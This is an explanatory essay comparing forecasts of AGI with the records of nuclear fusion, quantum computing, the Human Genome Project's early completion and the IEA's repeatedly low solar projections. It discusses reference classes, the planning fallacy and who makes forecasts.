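# Technologies that arrived ahead of forecast, and the comparison of AI with fusion

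## Early, late and the comparison with fusion

People who doubt forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with nuclear fusion power. Physicists have been trying since the 1950s to build power stations that run on the kind of reaction that heats the Sun, and for most of that time somebody has expected one within a generation, but none exists. Doubters often mention quantum computing too, which has had small working machines for years but little practical use for them. The AI they doubt is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. In a typical example, World of Weird Things' *how do you build the everything machine?* (2025), the blogger starts from the old joke that fusion is always 20 years away, calls it "harsh but fair", and extends it to AGI.

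Others answer with examples of technologies that arrived sooner than forecast. The Human Genome Project beat its official deadline, solar power exceeded energy agencies' projections year after year, and the first COVID-19 vaccines were in use within about a year of the outbreak. If AI follows the same pattern, it will arrive sooner than cautious forecasters expect.

Both sides argue from past cases to a new one. This is a respectable way to forecast, though it has a known weakness as well as known strengths.

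### Inside view and outside view

A forecaster who takes the inside view works from the details of the case, such as how the machine is supposed to work, which problems remain and how fast the team is solving them. A forecaster who takes the outside view sets most of those details aside and starts from how similar past cases turned out. Those past cases form a reference class, a set judged similar enough to the new case for their outcomes to guide the forecast. The base rate is the share of cases in the class that had a given outcome. If 8 of 40 comparable technologies arrived before their forecast dates, the base rate of early arrival is 20%, and an outside-view forecaster would start from 20% for the next technology and then adjust.

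The case for the outside view rests largely on the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take. GreaterWrong's *Inside/Outside View* describes an experiment by the psychologists Buehler, Griffin and Ross in which Japanese students expected, on average, to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked when they had finished similar work in the past, their average answer was also one day before the deadline, so they knew the accurate figure but didn't use it in their predictions.

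People disagree about how far this applies to technology. The economist Robin Hanson thinks that forecasts of the future should start from a reference class. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objects that this year's essay is very like last year's, while the invention of the internet is not much like the invention of agriculture, so each side can pick the class that suits it (he calls this "reference class tennis"). The objection has some force for AGI, since there are no earlier AGIs to count. As the EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* notes, people now also use the two terms for several other contrasts, such as one's own judgement against a judgement that allows for other people's disagreement, and some forecasters would like to drop them. Only the narrow sense, which contrasts the details of a case with the record of its class, matters for the fusion comparison.

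### Early against what?

A technology arrives ahead of forecast if it comes before the date, or passes the level, given in a named earlier forecast, target or scenario. Naming the source is essential because almost any technology is early compared with somebody's guess, and people use the word "forecast" for at least four different things.

One is a project's own target, the date or level that the project promises to reach. The genome deadline was of this kind. Managers may pad a target to be sure of meeting it, or stretch it to attract money, and a reader who sees only the date can't tell which. They can also change what counts as meeting the target. Helion, a fusion company backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at first expected its prototype Polaris to demonstrate net electricity, meaning more than the machine consumes, as soon as 2024. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion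 energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that the company's stated goal for Polaris is now "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which only requires converting some of the fusion energy into current. Helion says the fusion industry never defined "net electricity" well. That may be true, but a project that is free to reword its target can more or less ensure that it meets it on time.

An agency's scenario, by contrast, projects what follows if stated assumptions hold, for instance that governments keep their present policies. The agency may not call it a prediction. Solar projections are the well-known example. If solar power grows faster than in a scenario that assumed no new subsidies, but governments introduced some, then the policy assumption failed and the agency may still have understood solar panels well. To learn about the technology, one has to separate errors in the policy assumptions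 from errors about the panels.

An expert who gives a technology a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, and sees it arrive in 2029, hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because one in ten such forecasts should come true. Only a run of forecasts can show whether the expert's probabilities are any good. If a well-calibrated expert names the date by which each technology is as likely as not to exist, half of the technologies will arrive early. A list of technologies that beat such dates, however long, would therefore not be evidence that the expert was too cautious.

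Finally, experts sometimes call a technology remote or impossible, as some did with powered flight. Such statements usually give no date, so it is hard to say how far ahead of them the technology arrived. A single success does refute "impossible", and it shows that experts can be wrong in this way. We can't tell from these cases how often they are wrong, because the statements people still quote are mostly the embarrassing ones. This is an instance of selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases because of the result they are then used to demonstrate.

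Who made the forecast matters just as much. In the winter of 1979–80 Mike McCormack, a congressman from Washington state, introduced a bill to speed up American fusion research. Its requirements included a finished Engineering Test Facility by 1987. Physics Today reported in 1980 that the Department of Energy opposed the bill as unrealistically ambitious. Congress passed a milder version that October. *Public Law 96-386* (U.S. Congress, 1980) called for an engineering device by 1990 at the latest and a demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century". In his signing statement, *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980*, Carter (1980) gave the year 2000 for the plant and spoke of "considerable confidence" in controlled fusion. Even the milder targets were missed. Congress never appropriated the money that the act envisaged, so the failure reflects the politics of fusion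 as well as the physics.

John Holdren, a sceptic who trained as a plasma physicist and was President Obama's science adviser, writes in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024) that he would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050. A commercial reactor that opened in 2045 would be decades late by the enthusiasts' dates but five years early by Holdren's.

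Many of the best-known dates for fusion came from people who wanted to build or fund reactors, while the solar projections came from official agencies that didn't sell panels. Some of the difference between fusion's record and solar's may therefore come from who made the forecasts. AI has forecasters of both kinds, and a date from a company raising money to build AGI is more comparable to Helion's dates than to an energy agency's.

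### Fusion's record

Fusion releases energy when light atomic nuclei join, in practice usually deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The fuel has to be extremely hot, and the machine has to confine it, either with magnetic fields (most often in a ring-shaped device called a tokamak) or by compressing a tiny pellet with lasers. The usual measure of progress is the fusion gain, Q, which is the fusion power divided by the heating power that goes into the fuel. Even at Q = 1, where the two are equal, a machine is far from being a power station, because Q leaves out the electricity that runs the rest of the plant. In 2023 the Joint European Torus, a tokamak in England, averaged 11.6 megawatts of fusion power over six seconds against 35 megawatts of heating, a Q of about 0.33. Holdren estimates that this fusion power could have yielded about 7 megawatts of electricity, about a seventieth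 of the 500 or so megawatts that the whole facility drew. The National Ignition Facility in California, a laser machine, has passed Q = 1, counting only the laser energy that reaches the target. On Holdren's figures, its best shot, in April 2025, would have returned about an eightieth of the electricity it used. The facility fires perhaps two shots a day, while a power station would need about ten a second. A working plant would also have to make its own tritium, survive years of neutron bombardment, and sell electricity at a price customers will pay.

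In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, said that a method for releasing fusion energy in a controlled manner would come "within the next two decades", as quoted by Gateway House. Scientific American called the prediction one of the conference's major surprises. Time's *The Atomic Future* took it to mean useful electric power by 1975, and reported that some scientists found Bhabha highly optimistic while he insisted he was being conservative. People were soon joking that fusion was always the same number of years away. Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* could not trace the joke's source, but found one researcher's account of a 50-year version from the 1960s and a 1986 conference panel that put the figure at 25 or 30 years.

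Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, fitted trends to estimates from 45 publications dated 1986 to 2022. They conclude that the joke that fusion always stays the same number of years away is "proven wrong, technically speaking", because in straight-line fits the expected wait shrinks by 2.5 years per decade for a first demonstration plant and by 4.3 for a commercial plant. But neither trend is statistically significant (the p-values are 0.21 and 0.17). Curved fits do better, and they show optimism in the 1980s, a long period of pessimism that was deepest around 2006 for demonstration plants, and a recovery since. About a dozen of the 45 publications only repeat the joke. Takeda and colleagues included them, reasoning that a writer who repeats the joke probably shares the sentiment.

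Nearly all of those jokes concern commercial plants, so the forecasts for demonstration plants are the cleaner series. According to the paper's summary, scientists in the early 1990s expected a demonstration plant in 19.3 years, or around 2012, and scientists in 2023 expected one in 17.8 years, or around 2040. The expected wait had shortened by only a year and a half in three decades. The sample is small and the paper says that a systematic search was not possible, but it is hard to read these figures as a refutation of the joke.

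As of late 2026, fusion research is more active and better funded than ever, but there is still no fusion power station. Fusion for Energy, the European Union's fusion agency, counts about €20 billion of public and private money across China, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States between 2022 and 2025 (*Global Fusion Energy Trends*, 2026). No device yet combines high fusion performance with the duration and repeatability that a plant needs. The French tokamak WEST held a plasma for 1,337 seconds in February 2025, but such long runs have lower performance than the short record-setting ones. ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France, should start operating around 2034 and reach high performance in 2039, with a design gain of 10. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, is much closer to switching on its smaller device, SPARC. In *Why CFS is confident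 we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, an August post on the company's blog, Shankland (2026) wrote that operations would begin "in coming months" and that the design allows for a gain above 10, though the formal goal is above 2.

Helion has a contract to supply Microsoft from a plant called Orion. The company used to say on its website that Orion would produce electricity by 2028. It now promises "initial operations" that year, without defining them, and Neuhauser reports that a Helion executive has conceded that full power will not come before 2029 or 2030. Fusion for Energy cautions that many of the industry's dates are developers' targets that no outside body has validated. Sceptics will find this familiar, but machines under construction are a different kind of evidence from a speech in Geneva, and SPARC at least should give a result within a few years.

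### Quantum computing

Quantum computing is behind its enthusiasts' forecasts, but its history is shorter and its record less clear-cut than fusion's, with nothing like fusion's seventy years of missed dates. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1, and for certain problems they would need far fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break encryption on which much of the internet relies. Qubits lose their state easily, so engineers have to combine many unreliable ones into a single dependable "logical" qubit, and useful programs would need hundreds or thousands of those. Some predictions have failed. In 2018 Microsoft spoke of a commercial machine within five years, but in 2025 it was presenting an eight-qubit prototype whose workings other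 physicists disputed. Forecasts stated as probabilities are harder to judge. In 2015 the cryptographer Michele Mosca estimated a one-in-seven chance that a quantum computer would break a standard form of encryption, RSA-2048, by 2026, and an even chance by 2031. No machine has done it, an outcome to which his 2026 estimate gave a six-in-seven chance. In December 2024 Google reported that errors in a logical qubit fell as its engineers built it from more physical ones, a result the field had wanted for decades. IBM aims to have a large error-corrected machine in 2029.

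### The argument from fusion to AI

The fusion-style argument holds that forecasts of AI should be discounted because AI resembles technologies that kept slipping. Its rival, the solar-style argument, is that AI will outrun cautious forecasts because it resembles technologies whose steady growth forecasters kept expecting to stop. People seldom set the fusion-style argument out in full. Spelled out, it goes something like this:

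1. Well-informed people have repeatedly given dates for fusion power, and to a lesser extent for quantum computing, and the dates have passed without the technology.
2. AGI resembles these technologies in the ways that made their dates slip. It too has a long history of expert optimism, it needs solutions to problems that nobody has yet solved, and many of its forecasters have an interest in its seeming close.
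3. When a new case resembles a class of cases whose forecasts slipped, a forecaster should expect its forecasts to slip as well.
4. So AGI will probably come considerably later than its enthusiasts say.

That is an outside-view argument, and it depends mostly on the second premise. *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It says that scientists fully understand the physical laws behind fusion, agree on a blueprint that will work, and have a worldwide consortium with tens of billions of dollars to build it. The post argues that AGI has none of these advantages. Researchers do not agree on the rules that govern it, the general view is that scaling up existing designs will not produce it, and the biggest projects cost tens of millions of dollars (a large sum for an AI project when the post was written).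 The post concludes that AGI is no closer than commercial fusion and probably much further off.

This second version ranks the two technologies by the obstacles each faces, so it would stand even if nobody had ever made a bad prediction about fusion. It is an inside-view argument, and answering it requires facts about AI and fusion rather than the facts about forecasts needed to answer the first version. When a commenter asked for a more detailed understanding of the two fields, the author replied that people already understand in detail how to build a fusion reactor, but that one is still at least 15 years away.

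## The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project set out to read the whole sequence of human DNA, which is about 3 billion chemical units called bases. There are four kinds of base, and their order carries the instructions from which a body grows. The American government paid for most of the work, and laboratories in Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China took part. In April 2003 the project's leaders announced that they had finished, more than two years before the deadline they had given Congress. Few of the cases that people contrast with fusion have such a firm deadline or such good records, so we can check fairly precisely what was early about this one.

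### The plan of 1988

When biologists first discussed sequencing the human genome in the mid-1980s, many thought the idea was crazy or at least premature. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate, estimated that the work would take 100 years. Issues in Science and Technology's *Notes from a Revolution* points out that his estimate would have been about right if sequencing technology had stayed as it was in 1985.

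A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government, was more hopeful, though it agreed that the laboratories of the day couldn't do the job. Its report, *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988), estimated that a skilled worker could finish between 50,000 and 100,000 bases a year, at $1 to $2 per base. Even at the faster rate and the lower cost, the genome would have taken 30,000 person-years and $3 billion. The longest continuous stretch of human DNA that anyone had read was 150,000 bases, or 0.005% of the genome.

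The committee therefore proposed to spend about $200 million a year for 15 years, and to leave most of the sequencing until near the end, when it expected to have technology that nobody had yet built. Laboratories would first map the chromosomes and improve their methods five- to tenfold at a time. The committee wanted them to be able to sequence a billion bases a year by 2000, a goal it called ambitious, and after that the whole genome would be within reach.

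James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, became the first director of the programme at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which ran the project jointly with the Department of Energy. He declared that the project would officially start in 1990 and run until 2005. On 14 April 2003, the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of the NIH in charge, announced that the project was complete. NHGRI's press release *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) states that Congress had expected the project to cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars and finish by the end of 2005. It actually cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars.

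Both comparisons slightly overstate the project's success. The committee's report came out in April 1988, and the project finished 15 years later, in April 2003. The deadline was 2005 because Watson counted from 1990 and, according to *Managing “Big Science”* (Lambright, 2002), dismissed four years of earlier work at the Department of Energy. The committee presumably meant 15 years of full funding, so I wouldn't hold the project to 2003. Lambright also notes that the usual $3 billion figure covers only the American share. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, took on about a third of the sequencing.

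### How laboratories read DNA

The project relied on a method that the British biochemist Frederick Sanger and his colleagues published in 1977. A laboratory copies a short piece of DNA many times, always starting from the same point. It adds a small amount of an altered A, which stops the copying wherever a copy takes it up. Because this happens at random, the laboratory ends up with fragments that each end at one of the As in the sequence. It does the same for C, G and T.

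An electric field then pulls the fragments through a gel. Short fragments travel faster than long ones, and the gel can separate two fragments that differ in length by a single base. The order of the fragments therefore gives the order of the letters. For example, if the shortest fragment ends in G and the next two end in A, the sequence begins GAA.

One sequencing run of this kind could read only 250 to 500 bases, so the genome arrived in millions of fragments that had to be assembled. In *The Human Genome Project*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Collins (1998) compared the genome to a stack of books as tall as the Washington Monument. Francis Collins, a physician and geneticist, had taken over from Watson in 1993. "Shotgun" sequencing means cutting DNA into small random pieces, reading each piece, and using a computer to find the overlaps. The public project first divided the genome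 into larger pieces whose positions it had already mapped, so that each assembly was fairly small. People then closed the remaining gaps and resolved doubtful bases, a slow stage called finishing.

In the 1980s technicians usually read the gels by eye from X-ray film and entered the letters into a computer. Fluorescent dyes let a laser read the gels instead, and software turned the signals into letters and assembled the fragments. Robots took over much of the sample preparation. Around 1999, new machines replaced the slab of gel with hair-thin capillary tubes. These machines needed much less attention from staff and could run day and night.

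All of these were improvements to Sanger's method. The 1988 committee had left open whether the project would need fundamentally new technology, and in 1993 BioWorld quoted Collins complaining that the revolutionary techniques people had hoped for "simply have not materialized". The project finished without them, by making the old method much cheaper and running it on a great many pieces of DNA at once.

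In October 1998 the project's centres could finish about 90 million bases a year, at around 50 cents a base. At that rate the remaining 2.8 billion bases would have taken another 31 years. The goal for 2003 was 500 million bases a year at no more than 25 cents a base. By November 2002, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the centres had passed 1,400 million bases a year at under 9 cents each, a fifteenfold rise in capacity in four years. Costs at the start of the project are less certain. Collins told Congress that a base cost $10 in 1990, several times the National Research Council's 1988 estimate, and the fall in cost looks much steeper if measured from his figure.

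### A lead that appeared late

For most of the 1990s the project was well ahead on mapping but worryingly slow at sequencing. In 1993, Collins and Galas wrote in *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project* that laboratories might well reach the target cost of 50 cents a base but would still be too slow to sequence the whole genome. Meeting the 2005 deadline would require $100 million a year for sequencing technology alone, starting immediately. BioWorld reported Collins's view that sequencing had to become 100 times faster, and that Congress was providing only 60% of the money the National Research Council had thought necessary.

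Little of this showed in the project's record against its goals. Two years later, Collins (1995) wrote in *Evolution of a Vision* that the project had met or exceeded most of its goals, some of them early and all of them under budget. That was fair, but the goals for those years mainly concerned maps and methods. The sequencing goal for 1998 was only 80 million bases, mostly from simpler organisms such as yeast and worms. Serious human sequencing began with a pilot study in April 1996. According to BioCentury's *National Center for Human Genome Research other research news* (1996), the study was expected to sequence about 3% of human DNA in two years. By May 1998, on Lambright's figures, the project had spent $1 billion and sequenced 4% of the genome.

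In September 1998 the project's leaders proposed to finish by the end of 2003, two years sooner than planned. NHGRI's *Genome Project Leaders Announce Intent to Finish Sequencing the Human Genome* (1998) reported that public databases held 180 million bases of human sequence, 6% of the total. More than half of the project's 15 years had passed. Collins said, "We have always done better than we thought we could," but anyone judging by the fraction sequenced so far would have expected the project to miss even its original deadline.

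The fraction was misleading because output was growing so fast. From 6%, four doublings are enough to finish. But people can argue this about any project that has fallen behind, including those that never speed up, so an outsider would have needed another reason to believe it. Collins, Morgan and Patrinos give one in *The Human Genome Project* (2003). They write that by the time of a meeting in Houston in February 1999, when less than 15% of the genome was done, basic versions of everything the project needed already existed, including the automation, the assembly software and the better sequencing machines. The project still had to buy the equipment, make it work at scale and organise people around it.

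At Houston, Collins proposed to bring forward a "working draft" of the genome by 18 months, to the spring of 2000. The plan was a gamble because it required a tenfold rise in output within months, and earlier attempts to raise output more than two- or threefold in a year had nearly always failed. The new capillary machines came straight off the production line and performed poorly at first. But by January 2000 the project's 20 centres were together reading 1,000 bases a second, compared with about 1,000 a day at the best-equipped laboratories in the mid-1980s.

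The working draft changed the order of the work as well as its pace. The centres had been sequencing and finishing more or less in step, but now they would do the quick, automated sequencing for nearly the whole genome first and leave the slow finishing for later. The draft that President Clinton celebrated at the White House in June 2000 covered 90% of the gene-containing part of the genome, but it had about 150,000 gaps, and only 28% of what it covered was finished. Researchers looking for disease genes could already use it, but finishing it took nearly three more years.

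### The race with Celera

In May 1998 Craig Venter, a biologist who had left the NIH, announced that a new company would sequence the human genome in three years for $300 million. The company, Celera, planned to skip the mapping, cut up the whole genome at once and use a very large computer to assemble the pieces. Many experts thought this would fail. According to Seachrist, the geneticist Maynard Olson predicted that the plan would meet "catastrophic failure" at the assembly stage and leave more than 100,000 serious gaps.

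The timing suggests that competition from Celera helped the public project finish early, but doesn't prove it. In June 1998, a month after Venter's announcement, Collins told Congress that his advisers wanted the sequence by 2005, "and sooner if at all possible". By September the target was 2003. Lambright reports that the Wellcome Trust took three days to double its support for the Sanger Centre, its sequencing laboratory near Cambridge, to $330 million. Celera's parent company also made the new sequencing machines and sold them to both sides. Its president, Tony White, later said that "we set off an arms race and we were in the arms business".

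Collins accepted part of this account. Goodman, in *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003*, quotes him in 1998 as saying that the private plans had a "crystallizing effect", but that the public centres could already finish by 2003 and would go ahead even if Celera dropped out. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but independent evidence supports the claim. John Sulston, who directed the Sanger Centre, had wanted to speed up long before Celera existed. In his memoir, *The Common Thread* (2002), he describes asking the Wellcome Trust in December 1994 to help cover most of the genome by 2001. Lambright adds that Collins was discussing a faster, more centralised project with the heads of some centres in December 1997.

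Still, the official date stayed at 2005 for more than three years after Sulston's request. Collins had preferred to pay for pilot studies and see what they produced. Venter told Congress that even scientists inside the public project had feared that 2005 was optimistic. He was hardly neutral, but the 1993 plan shows that the worry was real. After Venter's announcement, Collins moved most of the work to five large centres, which eventually did about 85% of it, although in 1988 the National Research Council had advised against a few big production centres, at least at that stage.

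Lambright concludes that private competition sped up the project, and I think that is right, within limits. The new machines were coming anyway, and their manufacturer believed they would be enough to meet the 2005 deadline. The project would probably have finished on time or somewhat early without Celera, but the competition got the centres more money sooner and gave them a reason to put up with a crash programme.

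Celera's speed is a less useful example because the company did not do the whole job in three years for $300 million. It published its sequence in February 2001, on schedule, but it drew on data from years of publicly funded work. Sulston, a bitter rival, writes that his side therefore expected Celera's sequence to be the better one when the two sides exchanged papers, but found it no better overall.

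### What "finished" meant

In 1998, some of the project's advisers saw that an early finish might depend on how "complete" was defined. Goodman reports that several worried the project would simply call the sequence complete when 2003 arrived. They tried to prevent this by stating the exceptions in advance. The sequence would leave out highly repetitive DNA, such as that in the centromeres (the pinched regions of chromosomes, which matter in cell division), and would have gaps wherever laboratories could not stably copy and read the DNA with the technology of the time.

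The standard in 2003 was similar. A "finished" sequence had fewer than one error in 10,000 letters, and had gaps only where the technology of the time could not reliably resolve it. The project had reached this standard for about 99% of the gene-containing part of the genome, with fewer than 400 gaps. The National Research Council's 1988 committee would have accepted a less accurate sequence, with one error in 1,000 letters. Bruce Alberts, who chaired that committee, said the quality "would have amazed us".

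One weakness of this standard is that nothing the project was technically unable to do counts against it. If "finished" means as much as current technology can reliably read, a project with worse technology could also have finished, with more gaps. The wording of the target also loosened a little. In September 1998 NHGRI promised a "complete, highly accurate" sequence by the end of 2003, whereas the list of goals that Collins, Morgan and Patrinos published in April 2003 gave the target as 95% of the gene-containing part. The project comfortably passed 95% and had published its exceptions, so this change was much milder than Helion's change of goal. Still, the word "complete" in the 2003 announcements should not be taken literally.

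The Telomere-to-Telomere consortium published the first gapless human sequence in Science in the spring of 2022. It had 3.055 billion bases, nearly 200 million of them new, and filled in roughly the last 8% of the genome. It covered every chromosome except the Y, which followed in 2023. The consortium used machines that read many thousands of bases at a time, enough to span repetitive regions that the short reads of the 1990s could not. NHGRI had said in 2003 that closing the gaps would need new technologies and that the missing regions seemed to contain very few genes. Both statements proved correct, and the new sequence added about 100 genes thought to code for proteins to the roughly 20,000 already known.

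The project delivered nearly all of the useful sequence in 2003, more than two years before the 2005 deadline and about eight months before the tighter deadline it set itself in 1998. The 1988 committee's ultimate goal, the "complete nucleotide sequence", was reached about 16 years after 2005. The 2003 date matters more for most purposes, because biologists could do most of what they wanted with that version. One caveat to using the genome as an example of early arrival is that the last 8% took longer than all the rest.

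### The medical predictions

Congress had paid for the sequence largely in the hope of better medicine, and the leaders' forecasts about medicine were less accurate. At a White House press briefing on 26 June 2000, the day the working draft was announced, Collins predicted that genetic diagnosis of disease would arrive in about ten years and that treatments would begin to follow perhaps five years after that. In another 15 or 20 years, he thought, therapeutic medicine would be completely transformed.

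The first prediction partly came true. By 2010 doctors were starting to diagnose rare inherited disorders by sequencing patients' genes. But they learned little from the genetic tests then available for common diseases, where the potential benefit was greater. In 2010 the epidemiologist Nina Paynter and her colleagues published a study of about 19,000 American women who had been followed for 12 years. A score based on 101 genetic variants did not improve the prediction of heart disease once the researchers accounted for ordinary risk factors such as blood pressure and cholesterol. Collins himself wrote in Nature in 2010 that the consequences for clinical medicine had so far been modest.

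Treatments did begin to appear by 2015, though only a small number. In 2002 scientists at the Sanger Institute (formerly the Sanger Centre) used the new sequence to search tumours for mutations, and found that the BRAF gene was altered in most of the melanomas they examined. American regulators approved a drug aimed at that mutation in 2011. Other treatments took much longer. The first approved gene-editing therapy, for sickle-cell disease and a related blood disorder, works by switching off a gene. Researchers identified that gene's role in blood in 2007 and 2008 by comparing the genomes of many people, and British regulators approved the therapy in November 2023.

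Genomics had not transformed medicine by 2020. Doctors in some fields, especially cancer, had begun to use genetic tests to choose drugs, but doctors still prescribed most medicines without information about the patient's genome.

Other hopes had no date, so they can't be called early or late. In 2003 NHGRI called for tools to discover "in the near future" the inherited contributions to common diseases such as diabetes and heart disease. From 2007, large studies found hundreds of these contributions, mostly variants with very small effects. NHGRI also called for technology that could sequence anyone's genome for less than $1,000. In January 2014 the American company Illumina announced a system that it said could do this for about $1,000, provided the customer bought at least ten machines.

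To sequence the genome, laboratories repeated one measurement an enormous number of times, so each improvement in the machines sped up all of the work. Developing a treatment involves working out what a gene does, finding a way to act on it, and testing the result in patients for years, and faster sequencing machines help with only part of that.

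## Solar installations against official projections

Solar installations exceeded official projections year after year for about two decades, whereas the Human Genome Project beat a single deadline. People often cite a chart of these misses in arguments about forecasting, including forecasts of AI. The chart is less straightforward evidence than it looks, because the agency that made the projections maintains that they weren't forecasts.

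### The World Energy Outlook

The International Energy Agency (IEA) coordinates how its member countries, mostly wealthy Western ones, respond to energy crises. Every year it publishes the World Energy Outlook, a report on how the world might produce and use energy over the coming decades. Introducing *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025), the IEA calls the series "the most authoritative source of global energy analysis and projections".

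Each edition contains several scenarios. To build one, the agency's staff choose assumptions about what governments will do, run them through a large computer model of energy markets, and publish the results. *IEA* (Evans 2026), a Carbon Brief article on the latest edition, describes three main scenarios. The Current Policies Scenario includes only policies that are law or in force. The Stated Policies Scenario adds policies that governments have firmly developed but not yet put into effect, though it does not assume that they will keep their pledges. The Net Zero Emissions scenario works backwards from the goal of limiting global warming to 1.5°C by 2100 to what would achieve it.

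The 2006 edition of the IEA's World Energy Outlook began with a Reference Scenario that kept present policies. In 2010 the IEA added the New Policies Scenario, in which governments act on their commitments. This was the main scenario until the Stated Policies Scenario replaced it in 2019. All of these scenarios assume that governments do roughly what they have said they will do, and no more. The IEA also publishes separate renewable energy projections for the next five or six years, which it calls forecasts.

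These comparisons use three quantities that people often confuse. Total capacity is the most power that all the world's panels could deliver in strong sunlight. Annual additions are the capacity installed in one year. Both are measured in gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Electricity output, measured in terawatt-hours (TWh), is what the panels generate over a whole year, including nights and cloudy days.

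### Hoekstra's chart

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted the Outlook's projections of annual additions against actual additions. He used 13 editions from a 16-year period, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why does the IEA always underestimate solar energy's rapid growth* (2017). A thick black line shows actual additions curving steeply upwards. For each edition, a coloured line starts at the level installations had reached at the time, then runs nearly flat or slopes down. Each line starts higher than the last because the market had grown between editions. In Hoekstra's words, every edition since 2002 "has assumed the sector would hardly grow or even contract".

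A flat line on this chart means that the solar industry stops growing and installs the same amount of capacity each year. Total capacity still rises. If installers add 100 GW every year, it grows by 1,000 GW in a decade. It was odd to project a flat line repeatedly for a market that had been expanding by a quarter or more annually.

Some popular accounts get the numbers wrong. Energy Bulletin says the IEA predicted in 2000 that the world would have 18 GW of total solar capacity by 2020, and that installers added that much in a single year "seven years later". By the IEA's count, annual additions were still below 20 GW in 2010, so this happened about ten years after the prediction. The prediction was still far too low. The table below covers four more recent editions.

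| Edition and scenario | Quantity | Projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, New Policies | Total capacity | Just over 600 GW in 2035 | 773 GW by the end of 2020 |
| 2016, New Policies | Total capacity | 481 GW in 2020 | 773 GW in 2020 |
| 2018, New Policies | Annual additions | About 90 GW in 2035 | 605 GW in 2025 |
| 2022, Net Zero Emissions | Annual additions | Peak of 657 GW in 2040 | 605 GW in 2025 |

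pv magazine's *IEA renewables to rival coal by 2035* reported the 2012 projection at the time, and the world passed the projected level some 15 years early. The 2018 edition is the clearest example of Hoekstra's pattern. Installers had added 97 GW in 2017, and pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) describes a scenario in which annual additions slowly decline to about 90 GW by 2035. In 2025, installers added more than six times as much.

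The last row comes from a 2025 study by researchers at LUT University in Finland, which covered every edition of the Outlook from 1993 to 2022. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of the same university summarise it in a column for pv magazine. Even the IEA's most ambitious scenario had annual solar additions peaking in 2040 at a rate that the world had nearly reached by 2024. The study found that the Outlooks were largely accurate about total energy demand, even decades ahead, and went wrong mainly on wind and solar.

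The two rows on total capacity overstate the misses a little. The IEA projected the alternating-current capacity that solar plants can deliver, while the totals are for the direct-current capacity of the panels, which is larger. The difference is far too small to explain the gap between 773 GW and 481 GW, and comparing electricity output avoids the problem. The 2011 edition projected that solar panels would generate 740 TWh in 2035, and the 2012 edition raised this to 846 TWh. In 2025 they generated about 2,800 TWh, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

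### Why the projections were low

The most charitable explanation is that governments did more than the IEA had assumed. In *World Energy Outlook 2012* the agency wrote that renewable energy still needed subsidies in most cases, and that its main scenario would require them to rise from $88 billion in 2011 to almost $240 billion in 2035. Governments kept raising their targets. In 2008 China was aiming for 1.8 GW of solar capacity by 2020, and by the end of 2016 it had raised that target to 105 GW. China accounted for three-quarters of the growth in the world's solar installations over the five years to 2017.

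Stronger climate policy than expected can't be the whole explanation for the low projections, though. The 2012 edition also included the 450 Scenario, in which governments adopt policies strong enough to give an even chance of holding global warming to 2°C. In that scenario, solar panels generate 1,371 TWh in 2035. They actually generated twice that much in 2025, even though the IEA still considers the world on course for at least 2.4°C of warming. Governments may have favoured solar over other ways of cutting emissions, which could explain part of the difference.

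In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the American energy researcher Jonathan Koomey finds a contradiction in the reasoning behind the projections. The New Policies Scenario assumed that existing policies would be renewed whenever they were due to expire. Koomey asks why, if those policies had produced a decade of rapid growth, keeping them would stop that growth at once. Panels also get cheaper as factories make more of them, by 20–25% for each doubling of cumulative production on Koomey's figures, so even a constant 100 GW a year would have lowered prices substantially, which should have increased sales.

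The effects of policy and cost are also hard to separate. The IEA itself has described China's success as a "virtuous cycle" of government support and falling costs. As panels get cheaper, governments can afford higher targets, which make panels cheaper still. A model that holds policy fixed therefore omits part of the effect of falling costs on installations.

Koomey also suspects that the IEA's model arbitrarily limited how much wind and solar power an electricity grid could take. He recalls that when he and his colleagues examined the American government's energy model as it stood in 1999, they found three layers of such limits, which held wind power down even when the researchers added a high carbon tax. His suspicion about the IEA's model is conjecture, and Hoekstra complains that outsiders can't see how that model works. Lopez and his co-authors think it includes only grid-scale batteries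 and leaves out those in homes and electric cars, which could also store midday power. Leaving these out would make large amounts of solar power look harder to absorb than they are. But solar supplied only a little over 8% of the world's electricity in 2025, and Koomey himself can't see why limits on its share would flatten the projected lines from the first year.

There is better evidence that the IEA's cost assumptions were out of date. In 2015 the Energy Watch Group, which campaigns for renewables, found that solar projects had already reached the investment costs that the IEA assumed for 2025 to 2040 (pv magazine, *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious errors" says NGO*, 2015). In 2020 the IEA updated its assumptions about what developers pay to borrow money for wind and solar projects. Evans (2021) writes in *‘Exceptional new normal’* that this significantly raised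 the agency's projections.

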